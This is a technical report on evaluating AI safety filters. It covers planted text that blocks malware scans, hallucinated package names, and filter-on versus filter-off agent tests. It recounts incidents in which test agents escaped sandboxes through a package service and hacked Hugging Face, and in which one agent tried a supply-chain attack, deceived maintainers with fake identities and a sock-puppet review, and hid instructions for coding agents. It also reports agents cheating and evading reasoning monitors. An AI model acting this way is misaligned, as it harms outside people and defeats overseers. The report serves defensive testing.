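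The model and its filter are a plausible explanation for the different results, because Fable 5, which has strict biology filters, came out a few days before Cohen published. If Cohen used Fable 5, the results don't conflict. The text may matter just as much, because a long, explicit request for help with weapons is more likely to trigger a classifier than a few strings on the subject.

The task may have contributed too. A scanner's instructions to look for malware frame it as security work, and Guzmán Lorenzo recorded refusals under that framing even when the code was harmless.

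But his refusal counts are hard to apply to scanners because they come from a keyword search. The search would count "This is malware, do not run it" as a refusal, although a scanner should report that. He read ten of the answers and agreed with the search each time, but a scanner test needs a stricter definition of refusal, based on whether the answer contained a usable verdict.

His single runs with scrambled code show why. The model unscrambled and explained malware functions that he had scrambled completely. But when he only partly scrambled more realistic malware, it classed the whole file as malware and refused to read further. That response was a correct detection for a scanner, though it didn't help someone who wanted the code explained.

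The samples are as small as Cohen's. Guzmán Lorenzo ran 192 repeated tests through the API, but he used the weapons text only in exploratory work in Claude Code, where he ran each version once. One run used the weapons text by itself and another combined it with other material. With no refusals in those two runs, the true refusal rate could be as high as 78%. The malware functions were refused in all three runs, but their true refusal rate could be as low as 37%.

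A better test would change one thing at a time. A tester could take 30 malicious packages that the scanner normally catches and 30 benign ones, and make a copy of each with the planted text added. The tester would then scan all 120 packages twice, once with the scanner's real instructions and once with neutral ones, for a total of 240 scans.

- If benign files are blocked only when they contain the text, the text is the cause.
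- If malicious files are also blocked without it, the filter is reacting to malware, which is the broader problem that defenders have with these filters.
- If the blocks disappear with neutral instructions, the scanner's own wording is contributing.

Thirty files are enough to find a large effect but not to rule out a small one. If the filter blocked none of the 30 malicious files with planted text, the true blocking rate could still be nearly 10%. The tester should also try the text at different positions in the file. Cohen expects a scanner that submits the whole file at once to be blocked wherever the text is, while one that reads in order may stop at the top if the text is there. A scanner that submits a file in pieces might lose only the piece that contains the text.

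The tester can get realistic results by using the text from a real sample, and doesn't need to write new text about weapons. As with other harmful prompts, the tester should agree on these files with the provider first.

### What a missing verdict costs

Suppose a company uses a language model to scan 10,000 packages, of which 20 are malicious. Fifteen of the 20 contain text that always blocks the scan. The model catches 90% of the malicious packages it can analyse, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of benign packages. For simplicity, assume the model never calls a benign package malicious. On average, the results are:

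| | "Malicious" | "Clean" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 malicious packages | 4.5 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 9,980 benign packages | 0 | 9,960 | 20 |

If the software treats packages without a verdict as clean, the company catches only 4.5 of the 20 malicious packages. If it instead sends them to a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the company catches 19.5. This takes about 35 reviews, of which 15 find malware, so the reviews are worth doing. With a reviewer who catches only 80% of the malware, the company would still catch 16.5.

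Leaving out scans with no verdict would hide the problem, because the detection rate would then be 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, the same as if no attacker had used the text. The rate has to include all 20 malicious packages, which makes it 22.5%.

A scan can also end without a verdict when no filter is involved. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested models on programming requests and found that one reasoning model, MiniMax-M3, used up its whole output allowance on 28 of 361 prompts before answering. They didn't test malware scanning, but a scanner needs to handle this outcome too, and anyone measuring the filter's effect needs to count it separately.

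The number of reviews depends on the false-block rate. If the rate were 2% instead of 0.2%, the reviewer would get about 215 packages, and only 7% of them would be malicious. An attacker could also publish harmless packages with the planted text to waste the reviewer's time. A thousand such packages would raise the workload from 35 reviews to 1,035. Cohen suggests treating the planted text as evidence against a package, and a company that held such packages automatically would avoid most of this work. The company would have to make exceptions for legitimate packages that contain similar text, such as test data for safety filters.

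Other checks reduce the damage further. Cohen lists several signs that would have exposed his sample without a language model. One was an installation script in a package that supposedly contained only type definitions, which don't need to run any code.

Suppose conventional rules catch 80% of malicious packages, independently of the model. Without planted text, the model and the rules together catch 19.6 of the 20. If 15 packages contain the text and the company still treats a missing verdict as clean, they catch 16.9. The text therefore lets 2.7 more packages through, compared with 13.5 if the company relied on the model alone. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because heavily scrambled code can defeat both, so a tester should measure the combined system directly.

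### Failures outside the filter's categories

A model can also weaken a supply chain while it answers a perfectly ordinary request, and then the filter has nothing to detect.

**Invented packages.** If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on 270 impossible requests, including requests to use packages, compiler settings or algorithms that don't exist. They also tested the models on 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled.

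The models wrote unfounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and correctly declined 31%. They treated nonexistent npm packages as real in 94% of responses, compared with 87% for Rust packages, 63% for PyPI and 33% for Java. When asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", an npm package that has never existed, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of settings and a security tip.

The 94% reported by Dasu and colleagues is how often models accepted a nonexistent package when the request named it. That rate will be much higher than the rate at which models invent packages unprompted. The result matters most when a developer gets a wrong name from somewhere else, such as another model's answer or a web page written by an attacker. The figure also rests on only 12 npm requests. For ten of them, at least 16 of the 17 models accepted the false name, so testing more models on the same requests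 would add little information.

Larger models were only somewhat better. The five largest accepted false npm and Rust packages in 85% of responses, compared with 100% for the four smallest. MiniMax-M3 was the exception at 50%. The study didn't test the leading hosted models or models that could look up a name in a registry, so its rates may not apply to current coding tools.

The wording of the request also changed the results. Across all the impossible requests, models wrote unfounded code 64% of the time when the request was for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone who said they were learning. A tester should therefore word requests the way the company's developers do.

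Adding up refusals across this test and a malware scan would give a meaningless total, because a model is right to decline to use a nonexistent package, but declining to analyse a suspicious package leaves the user unprotected. The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 requests that they could fulfil.

A content filter would normally let all these requests through, because loading settings from a file or formatting text isn't dangerous. It can still affect the outcome if it hands a coding task to a fallback model. Models wrote unfounded code for between 23% and 90% of impossible requests, so switching models could change the risk considerably. The tester should run the same requests on the fallback model, and on any open-weight model that developers use after a block.

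The tester can score the answers by extracting every package name and looking it up in the registry as it stood on the day of the test. This is more reliable than asking another model, but it can miss a false name that an attacker has already registered or that belongs to a real but unrelated package. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files, but the PyPI package with that name does something else.

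**Misleading names in code.** Guzmán Lorenzo's main experiment shows another way a model can mislead a reviewer without refusing. He gave parts of the harmless program wrong names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes things apart, then scrambled the code and asked Opus 4.6 to unscramble it. The model kept the wrong names in all 12 runs of one test, including those where he told it to check each name against the mathematics. In a separate test, asking for a fresh version of the program reduced this to one run in five.

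The comments beside the wrong names usually described the code correctly, so the model had often identified what the code did. He also didn't test whether innocent names could hide real malware. But such names could mislead a reviewer who skims the reconstructed code, and they wouldn't trigger a filter. A scanner test should include some malicious code with harmless-sounding names and check whether the verdict changes.

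**Insecure code.** A model can also write code that works but that attackers can exploit. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) covers DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests in total. It scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

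CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without trigger words, according to the text of the study in SMEStreet's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. Adding certain words to the system prompt could raise that rate by up to 50% in relative terms, from 19% to about 28%. Some of these words concerned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The flaws included passwords written directly into the code and unsafe handling of users' input.

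The largest increase is probably an overestimate, because picking the highest of many measured rates tends to pick one that chance has pushed up. Each set of trigger words had 250 answers, but these came from only 50 tasks. If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 250 carry about as much information as 83 independent answers, and a measured rate of 28% would have a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 38%. A similar increase across many sensitive terms would be better evidence than the highest figure.

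The effect almost certainly comes from the model, not a separate filter. Botcrawl's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code* says that CrowdStrike tested the open version directly, without the restrictions in DeepSeek's app or API. Also, a typical filter blocks an answer or lets it through without rewriting the code.

CrowdStrike suggests, in a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values and accidentally taught it to associate certain words with bad behaviour. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. The accidental explanation is reasonable, but testing it would require a copy of the model from before that training. The results alone show only a correlation between the words and insecure code.

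Turning off a filter would therefore not fix this problem, and adding one for dangerous subjects would probably not detect it. A tester can look for similar effects in a hosted model by giving it ordinary coding tasks with and without a sensitive phrase in the system prompt, each with the filter on and off, and running the same security checks on all the code. If the phrase makes the code less secure by the same amount whether the filter is on or off, and the same model wrote every answer, the cause is in the model.

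## Test agents with the filter on and off

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody requested, because it chooses many of its own steps and some may fall outside the task its operator set. To learn how often that happens and whether a filter reduces it, a tester has to run the same agent with the filter on and with it off. Most published tests ran agents only with the filter off, and several of those tests reached real people and companies.

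### Why evaluators turn the filter off

When a filter blocks a request, the tester can't see what the model would have done next. Suppose a simulated attack has ten stages and the filter stops every run at stage 2. A model that could have finished all ten gets the same score as one that would have failed at stage 3. The provider needs to tell the two models apart because an attacker may get past the filter and because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards.

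OpenAI (2026) therefore estimates a model's maximum hacking ability without the classifiers it uses in production. Britain's AISI does the same, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and also gave its agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it.

With the filter off, the results no longer describe the product customers use, since nobody can buy the models in the configurations AISI tested. The test can also harm outsiders, because testers tell a capable, unfiltered agent to attack something.

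Even as a measure of ability, a filter-off score needs to be checked for cheating, because successful cheating makes a model look better at hacking than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the test software. Asking a model whether it cheated isn't enough, because models didn't reliably report their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

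### The July 2026 incident at AISI

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent attacks to find a hidden piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. On 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. They searched the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

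| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack on a real open-source project. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of about 34.5 hours from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for words related to its task. It found an unrelated project, apparently mistook it for part of the test, and proposed a change containing malicious code.

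The agent then tried several ways to get the change accepted. It hid instructions for coding agents in a bug report, and it used invented names to email the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. After another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then posted a supposedly independent review from a second account, timed to appear a few minutes after the denial.

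A maintainer refused the change. A user who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI found no real-world harm but says only human vigilance prevented a worse result in several cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. According to OpenAI (2026), the agent used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public, tried to get around account limits, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a test-environment server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

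#### Causes and caveats

AISI attributes the actions to both the agent's persistence and AISI's own choices. The task was hard, and in some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which made it falsely appear to the agent that the task was impossible within the rules. The prompt listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack and several systems it wasn't, but didn't explain how the agent could use the internet or forbid it to deceive people. AISI used general security monitoring, which detected the traffic only after the fact. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI's technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible factor.

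Some commentators attribute the attacks mostly to the test setup. Willison was not at all surprised that agents with internet access and no cyber filter attacked real targets. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* warns against treating such cases as escapes, since some evaluators had deliberately given their agents internet access or very vague prompts.

They are right that no agent broke out of AISI's test environment. But open access explains how the agent could reach the maintainers, not why it lied to them. The impossible tasks don't fully explain it either, because in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

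AISI can't say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. An agent that thought the maintainers were characters in an exercise would be less worrying in one sense, but an operator couldn't rely on it to recognise real people next time.

AISI has since begun adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. Its staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and they are adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules. AISI is also auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour. In an update of 1 October, it described recent security changes and said that work remains.

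### Why the 19 actions are not 19 observations

AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence. The count also depends on where one action ends and the next begins. Chaos Labs mentions a run that created 145 GitHub repositories (project folders), which AISI can't have counted one by one if its total was 19.

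The number of runs with at least one unsanctioned action is a better measure. Mythos 5 had 9 such runs out of 43 (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 out of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol.

But the runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Sol's only run with unsanctioned actions involved another agent's token. Some of the later agents might have stayed within scope if they had found nothing to reuse.

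If only three of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have gone out of scope without help from an earlier run, the rate would be 3 of 43, or 7%. With so few runs, that is too close to Sol's 3% to show a difference between the models. AISI's results show that Mythos 5 can go out of scope, but they are weak evidence about how much more often it does so than Sol.

The clean record of the other five models is even weaker evidence. Each model had about nine runs, and one that went out of scope in a quarter of its runs would still have a 7.5% chance of staying in scope in all nine.

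### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour in a simulation that involved no real maintainers. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of the model, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

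OpenAI's own results seem to point the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's launch announcement, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives another figure from AISI's tests, 60 of 499 runs (12%).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
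| AISI's simulations, published 28 September | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI's result in the Astra system card | – | 12% (60 of 499) |
| OpenAI's test of staying on the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

The gap between AISI's two figures for Astra, 12% and 29.2%, is too large to be due to chance. If the 499 runs were independent, the 95% interval around 12% would be about 9.5% to 15%. Most likely, the two figures cover different sets of runs or count different things. For example, Astra could have attacked in 29.2% of about 205 runs that offered an easy opportunity and in almost none of the other 294, which would give 12% overall. The two figures therefore shouldn't be averaged, and they don't show that Astra got worse during September.

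The disagreement about which model behaves better is more important. It may arise because completing an attack requires ability as well as a tendency to attack. Suppose Sol tried an attack in 42% of runs and succeeded in 15% of those attempts, while Astra tried in 36.5% and succeeded in 80%. Sol would complete an attack in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, even though Astra tried less often. Ability is probably only part of the explanation, because AISI reports in its summary that Astra conducts unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

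Training may also have helped Astra more in OpenAI's test than in AISI's. OpenAI trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope, and a model can learn to do this in familiar situations without doing it in new ones. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to acknowledge that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings. The card also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, meaning that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test.

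A third comparison favours Astra. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models and, as Socket reports, recorded 34 severe flags for Astra (about 0.06%) and 73 for Sol (about 0.13%). Astra may therefore be safer than Sol in everyday coding but more dangerous when it has to attack a network and has a route through someone else's project. An operator should give most weight to the test closest to the intended use.

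These results don't show what a filter would have stopped. AISI had turned the filters off, so its 29.2% would be the same whether a filter would have blocked all of Astra's simulated attacks or none of them. The other percentages describe how the models behaved, but they don't come from matched runs with the filter on and off, which would isolate its effect.

### The OpenAI test behind the Hugging Face intrusion

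AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI tried to keep its agents offline, and they got out anyway.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything else. The agents couldn't reach the internet directly, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that had internet access.

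According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first left each other messages in Artifactory in May 2026, during training runs. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to make it fetch web pages for them. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time, but the leaders who later handled the incident weren't aware of its significance.

OpenAI had another chance to stop the evaluation on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced the activity to the agents' message board and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

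The agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face's responders were already investigating the attack when OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

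The tasks themselves encouraged the agents to look for another way. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to find and use the board.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept looking for a proper solution because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found the answer, though OpenAI's version did not.

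The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the problem, and some declined to take part. One that was planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this effect.

### Other tests that reached real companies

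A simple mistake can also connect a test to the outside world. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers, told OpenAI models that they had no internet access, but its test environment was connected by mistake. The fictional target in one task had the same name as a real website. OpenAI says the model exploited a basic flaw in the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then used credentials it found there.

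Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* mentions that Claude had hacked three companies. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the cause was misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that a malicious package Mythos 5 produced during a safety test ran on 15 systems.

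The four cases had different network failures, so no single network rule would have prevented them all.

| Who ran the test | Intended internet access | How agents reached outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open | They used the access they had |
| OpenAI | None, except through a package service | They exploited flaws in the package service |
| Irregular | None | A configuration mistake left the internet open |
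| Anthropic | Not stated in Anadolu's account | Misconfigured evaluations |

### What a filter would have stopped

The nearest thing to a filter-on comparison is the set of checks that OpenAI carried out after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports four results:

- The filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe.
- The production system prompt and harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its level with a simple research prompt.
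- A second model that reviews an agent's actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.
- The monitors that now read its agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes the second and third results as preliminary. Only the first is about a filter on hacking requests. The hundredfold reduction came from the prompt and harness, not from the filter.

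Flagging a recorded action doesn't show that blocking it would have stopped the agent, which might have tried something else. The monitoring result is also weaker because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise these behaviours after learning about them. Alerts help only if someone acts on them, and in June staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

Monitoring written reasoning may also work less well on other models. In AISI's study of cheating, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, and was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information.

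No such check exists for AISI's incident, and a filter's likely effect varies by action. The malicious code in the proposed change is the kind of content a cyber filter is meant to detect, but the fake review praising the change would resemble ordinary conversation if the filter checked it alone. The filter might have been triggered long before either action, because the assigned task was itself an attack on a network.

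If the filter ends every run at the first hacking step, the agent will take no unsanctioned actions in the filter-on runs, but only because it never gets far enough to take one. That result would be accurate for customers who ask for hacking, but it couldn't be used to draw conclusions about customers who ask for something else.

A tester therefore also needs tasks that the filter allows. A case from OpenAI's investigation is a good model. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open without internet access, and it tried to exploit Artifactory to reach them. A filter on requests would allow the spreadsheet task because it looks harmless, so only a check on the agent's actions could detect the problem.

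The filter's effect also has to be separated from the effect of the rest of the product. In this invented example, a tester runs the same 200 tasks in three configurations:

| Configuration | Runs with an unsanctioned action |
|---|---|
| Filter off, research prompt and harness | 60 |
| Filter off, production prompt and harness | 9 |
| Filter on, production prompt and harness | 3 |

The first and last rows differ by 57 runs with unsanctioned actions. The middle row shows that the prompt and harness account for 51 of those and the filter for only 6. Without the middle row, a provider might credit the filter with all 57 and spend money on a better one.

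### A procedure for filter-off and filter-on runs

The capability runs come first, because they show what the safeguards have to contain. They need the strictest controls, since the filter is off.

1. **Check the tasks.** Someone should complete each task by the intended route, in the environment the agent will use. Tasks that nobody has solved belong in a separate group with tighter limits. Every agent needs a permitted way to stop and report that a task seems broken.
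2. **Write down the scope.** The prompt should list the systems the agent may attack, explain what it may use the network for, and forbid it to contact people or open accounts. These instructions make violations easier to identify, but the test must stay safe if the agent ignores them.
3. **Close the network.** Tools should be installed before the run. If an agent needs something later, it should get it from a fixed copy that has no connection to the internet, because a live package service can become a way out. Simulated websites and maintainers can replace real ones, with addresses ending in ".test", which no real website can use.
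4. **Separate the runs.** Each run needs its own credentials and storage, and the tester should delete everything it leaves behind before the next one starts. This keeps agents from helping each other and makes the results closer to independent.
5. **Watch the runs live.** Monitors should cover network traffic and actions as well as written reasoning. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. A capability test can be stricter and stop automatically at the first attempt to reach a forbidden address, since a false alarm costs only a repeated run.
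6. **Prepare to notify outsiders.** The tester needs a list of contacts and the authority to use it at any hour. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises organisations to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, credentials and outside contacts. It is better to find a gap in the logs during a rehearsal than after an incident.

The matched runs use the same model version and tasks in the deployed configuration, with the production prompt, harness, filter and monitors. The network limits stay in place because the filter may miss something. The tester also repeats these runs with only the filter turned off, to isolate its effect.

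OpenAI gave some ExploitGym agents a far larger reasoning budget than its customers can use, and those agents caused more trouble. A filter comparison therefore needs the same budget with the filter on and off, and a test of the public product needs the budget that customers get. If the two budgets differ, the tester needs runs with each.

Each filter-on run then goes into one of four groups:

- The filter ended the run before the agent tried anything out of scope.
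- The agent tried an unsanctioned action and a safeguard blocked it, with a note of which safeguard it was.
- An unsanctioned action got through.
- The run finished without an attempt.

Only the second group shows a safeguard directly stopping an unsanctioned action. If the first group is large, the hacking tasks can't show much about unsanctioned actions in the deployed product, so the tester should rely on the ordinary tasks instead.

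The report should separate the capability results from the results for the deployed configuration. For the filter-off runs, it should give the share of tasks the model solved by the intended route and, separately, the share of runs with an unsanctioned action. For the deployed configuration, it should give the share of runs in which an unsanctioned action got through, with hacking tasks and ordinary tasks on separate lines. It should give the number of runs used to calculate each percentage.

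## Weigh the risks against one another

Tests of a filter produce results in different units: harmful requests answered, hours defenders lose, malicious packages that get past a scan, and agent runs with an unsanctioned action. A stricter setting usually improves some of these figures and worsens others. Even without putting a number on it, whoever chooses the setting is deciding how much of one harm to accept to avoid another.

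### The blocking threshold

Take a single request. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, H the cost of answering it if it is harmful, and C the cost of blocking it if it is legitimate. Answering costs pH on average, and blocking costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (C + H).

Only the ratio of H to C matters, so any unit works. In this invented example, one unit is the loss to an ordinary user from a false block.

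| Situation | C | H | Block when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Incident responder during an attack | 20 | 99 | about 17% |
| The same responder, when attackers have good substitutes | 20 | 20 | 50% |

In the first row, the filter should block a group of similar requests even if 98 of every 100 are legitimate. Per 100 requests, the 98 false blocks cause a loss of 98, while answering the two harmful requests would cause a loss of 198. Low precision alone therefore doesn't prove that a filter is too strict.

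H is the extra harm that an answer causes, which may be much less than the harm the attacker does. If a blocked attacker can get nearly the same help from an open-weight model, H is small even when the attack is serious. Substitutes can also reduce C, the harm that a block causes. If the responder has a self-hosted model ready and this lowers C from 20 to 2, the threshold in the second row drops from 17% to 2%, which would justify a much stricter filter.

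The p in the formula must be the actual probability that a request is harmful, and a filter's score often isn't. Suppose a developer trained a filter on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A text that scores 0.9 is then nine times as common among harmful requests as among legitimate ones. On a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds that this text is harmful are 9 × 1/999, so p is only about 0.9%. A 1% threshold there corresponds to a score of about 0.91 and a 17% threshold to a score of about 0.995, so a tester who entered 0.17 as the score threshold would block far too many requests.

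### Compare two settings

Most testers can't observe p for each request, but they can count errors under two settings. The base-rate example had 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Suppose the provider considers a looser setting:

| | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 85% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Missed misuse | 50 | 150 |
| False blocks | 4,995 | 999 |

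The looser setting removes 3,996 false blocks but lets 100 more harmful requests through, so it is better only if 100H is less than 3,996C, which means H is less than about 40C. If H is 99C, the stricter setting is better, with a total harm of 9,945C compared with 15,849C for the looser one. If H is 20C, the looser setting is better, with a total harm of 3,999C compared with 5,995C for the stricter one.

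The threshold formula gives the same answer. If both settings use the same classifier, they differ on 4,096 requests, and 100 of those (2.4%) are harmful. Blocking all 4,096 is worthwhile when C/(C + H) is below 2.4%, which means H is above about 40C.

The stricter setting's overall precision of 16% implies a break-even of about 5C, which is the right figure for comparing the stricter setting with no filter. Using it here would be a mistake because the 16% includes all the easy cases that the looser setting would also catch.

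The counts should also include only outcomes that the filter changes. If the model would have refused half of the 100 extra harmful requests by itself, but none of the legitimate ones, the break-even doubles to about 80C.

### Add failed scans and delayed incident response

Some false blocks cost far more than C, so they need terms of their own:

total cost = mH + fC + sS + dD.

Here m is the number of harmful requests missed and f is the number of ordinary false blocks. s is the number of malicious packages users install because a scan ended with no verdict, and each costs S. Defenders lose d hours during an attack, and each hour costs D.

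Suppose that 96 of the 3,996 extra false blocks under the stricter setting stop package scans or requests from incident responders. Together they lead to 5 malicious installations at 200C each and 30 hours of delay at 50C an hour. The looser setting then saves

3,900C + 1,000C + 1,500C = 6,400C,

and the break-even rises from 40C to 64C. The 96 blocks no longer count at the ordinary rate, because the tester would otherwise count them twice.

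The scan term depends heavily on whether the customer's software holds or installs packages that receive no verdict. The filter setting may not change this term at all, because someone who writes text to trigger a refusal can make it blatant enough to trigger the looser setting too. If so, the term doesn't affect the comparison between the two settings.

The delay term counts only hours in which faster work could have limited the damage. Responders who switch quickly to another model after a block lose only the time the switch takes. This holds even for a hard stop, which is what the trade publication Forkast calls the blocks at Hugging Face. If attackers were active during 3 of the 30 hours in the example, the delay term would fall to 150C and the break-even to just over 50C.

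### Where expected cost fails

Some harms are so large and so rare that nobody can estimate how much they add to H, the average harm of a missed harmful request. Suppose a missed request normally does 20C of harm but has a small chance of leading to a disaster that does 10 million C. If that chance is one in a million, H rises to 30C and the looser setting is still better. If it is one in 10,000, H rises to 1,020C and the stricter setting is much better. Testers can't realistically tell these two cases apart, because ruling out the higher chance would mean following about 30,000 missed requests to their real-world outcomes and finding no disaster. A false block could also end in disaster, for example if it delays a repair at a power company, so the uncertainty doesn't automatically favour the stricter filter.

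A single total also doesn't show who bears the harm. A provider loses a little when it blocks a hospital's security team, and it may lose a lot when a newspaper reports that criminals used its model. Suppose it bears 10% of the harm from false blocks and 50% of the harm from misuse, and H is 20C. The provider then loses 10C from a missed request and 0.1C from a false block, a ratio of 100. It will choose the stricter setting, although the looser one does less total harm. A tester should therefore report the harm to defenders, other users and victims of misuse separately before adding it up.

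Legitimate users can lose access to a model even when a filter failure is only alleged. This happened under the American export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* links at least partly to the reported jailbreak. Defenders who want looser filters therefore have their own reason to want a provider's protection against misuse to be convincing.

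Attackers can also change the error rates by retrying. Suppose each of the 1,000 harmful requests comes from a different attacker, who can try three times with independent results. The stricter setting lets about 143 attackers through and the looser one 386. The difference between the settings grows from 100 to 243, and the break-even falls from 40C to about 16C, which favours the stricter setting. But if each attacker can try 50 times, 923 get past the stricter setting and nearly all 1,000 get past the looser one. The difference shrinks to 77 and the break-even rises to about 52C. Because retries can favour either setting, a tester needs to know roughly how many attempts an attacker gets before the provider suspends the account.

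### The trouble with one weighted score

A common shortcut is to weight each error rate and pick the setting with the lowest total. Abdulkadir did this when searching for good filter settings, using weights of 0.4 for successful malware requests, 0.4 for successful jailbreaks, 0.1 for harmless prompts whose answers his classifier flagged, and 0.1 for response time.

The ranking of two of Abdulkadir's 48 combinations depends on the weights. Jailbreaks succeeded 90% of the time against both. Malware requests succeeded 38% of the time against the first and 42% against the second, while the classifier flagged 30% of the harmless prompts with the first and 16% with the second. Leaving out response time, the first scores 0.542 and the second 0.544, so the first is slightly better (lower is better). Doubling the weight on harmless prompts would reverse the order. The 4-point difference in malware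 is also only two prompts out of 50. Abdulkadir says that he picked the weights by hand and that a real deployment would probably treat the measures as separate objectives.

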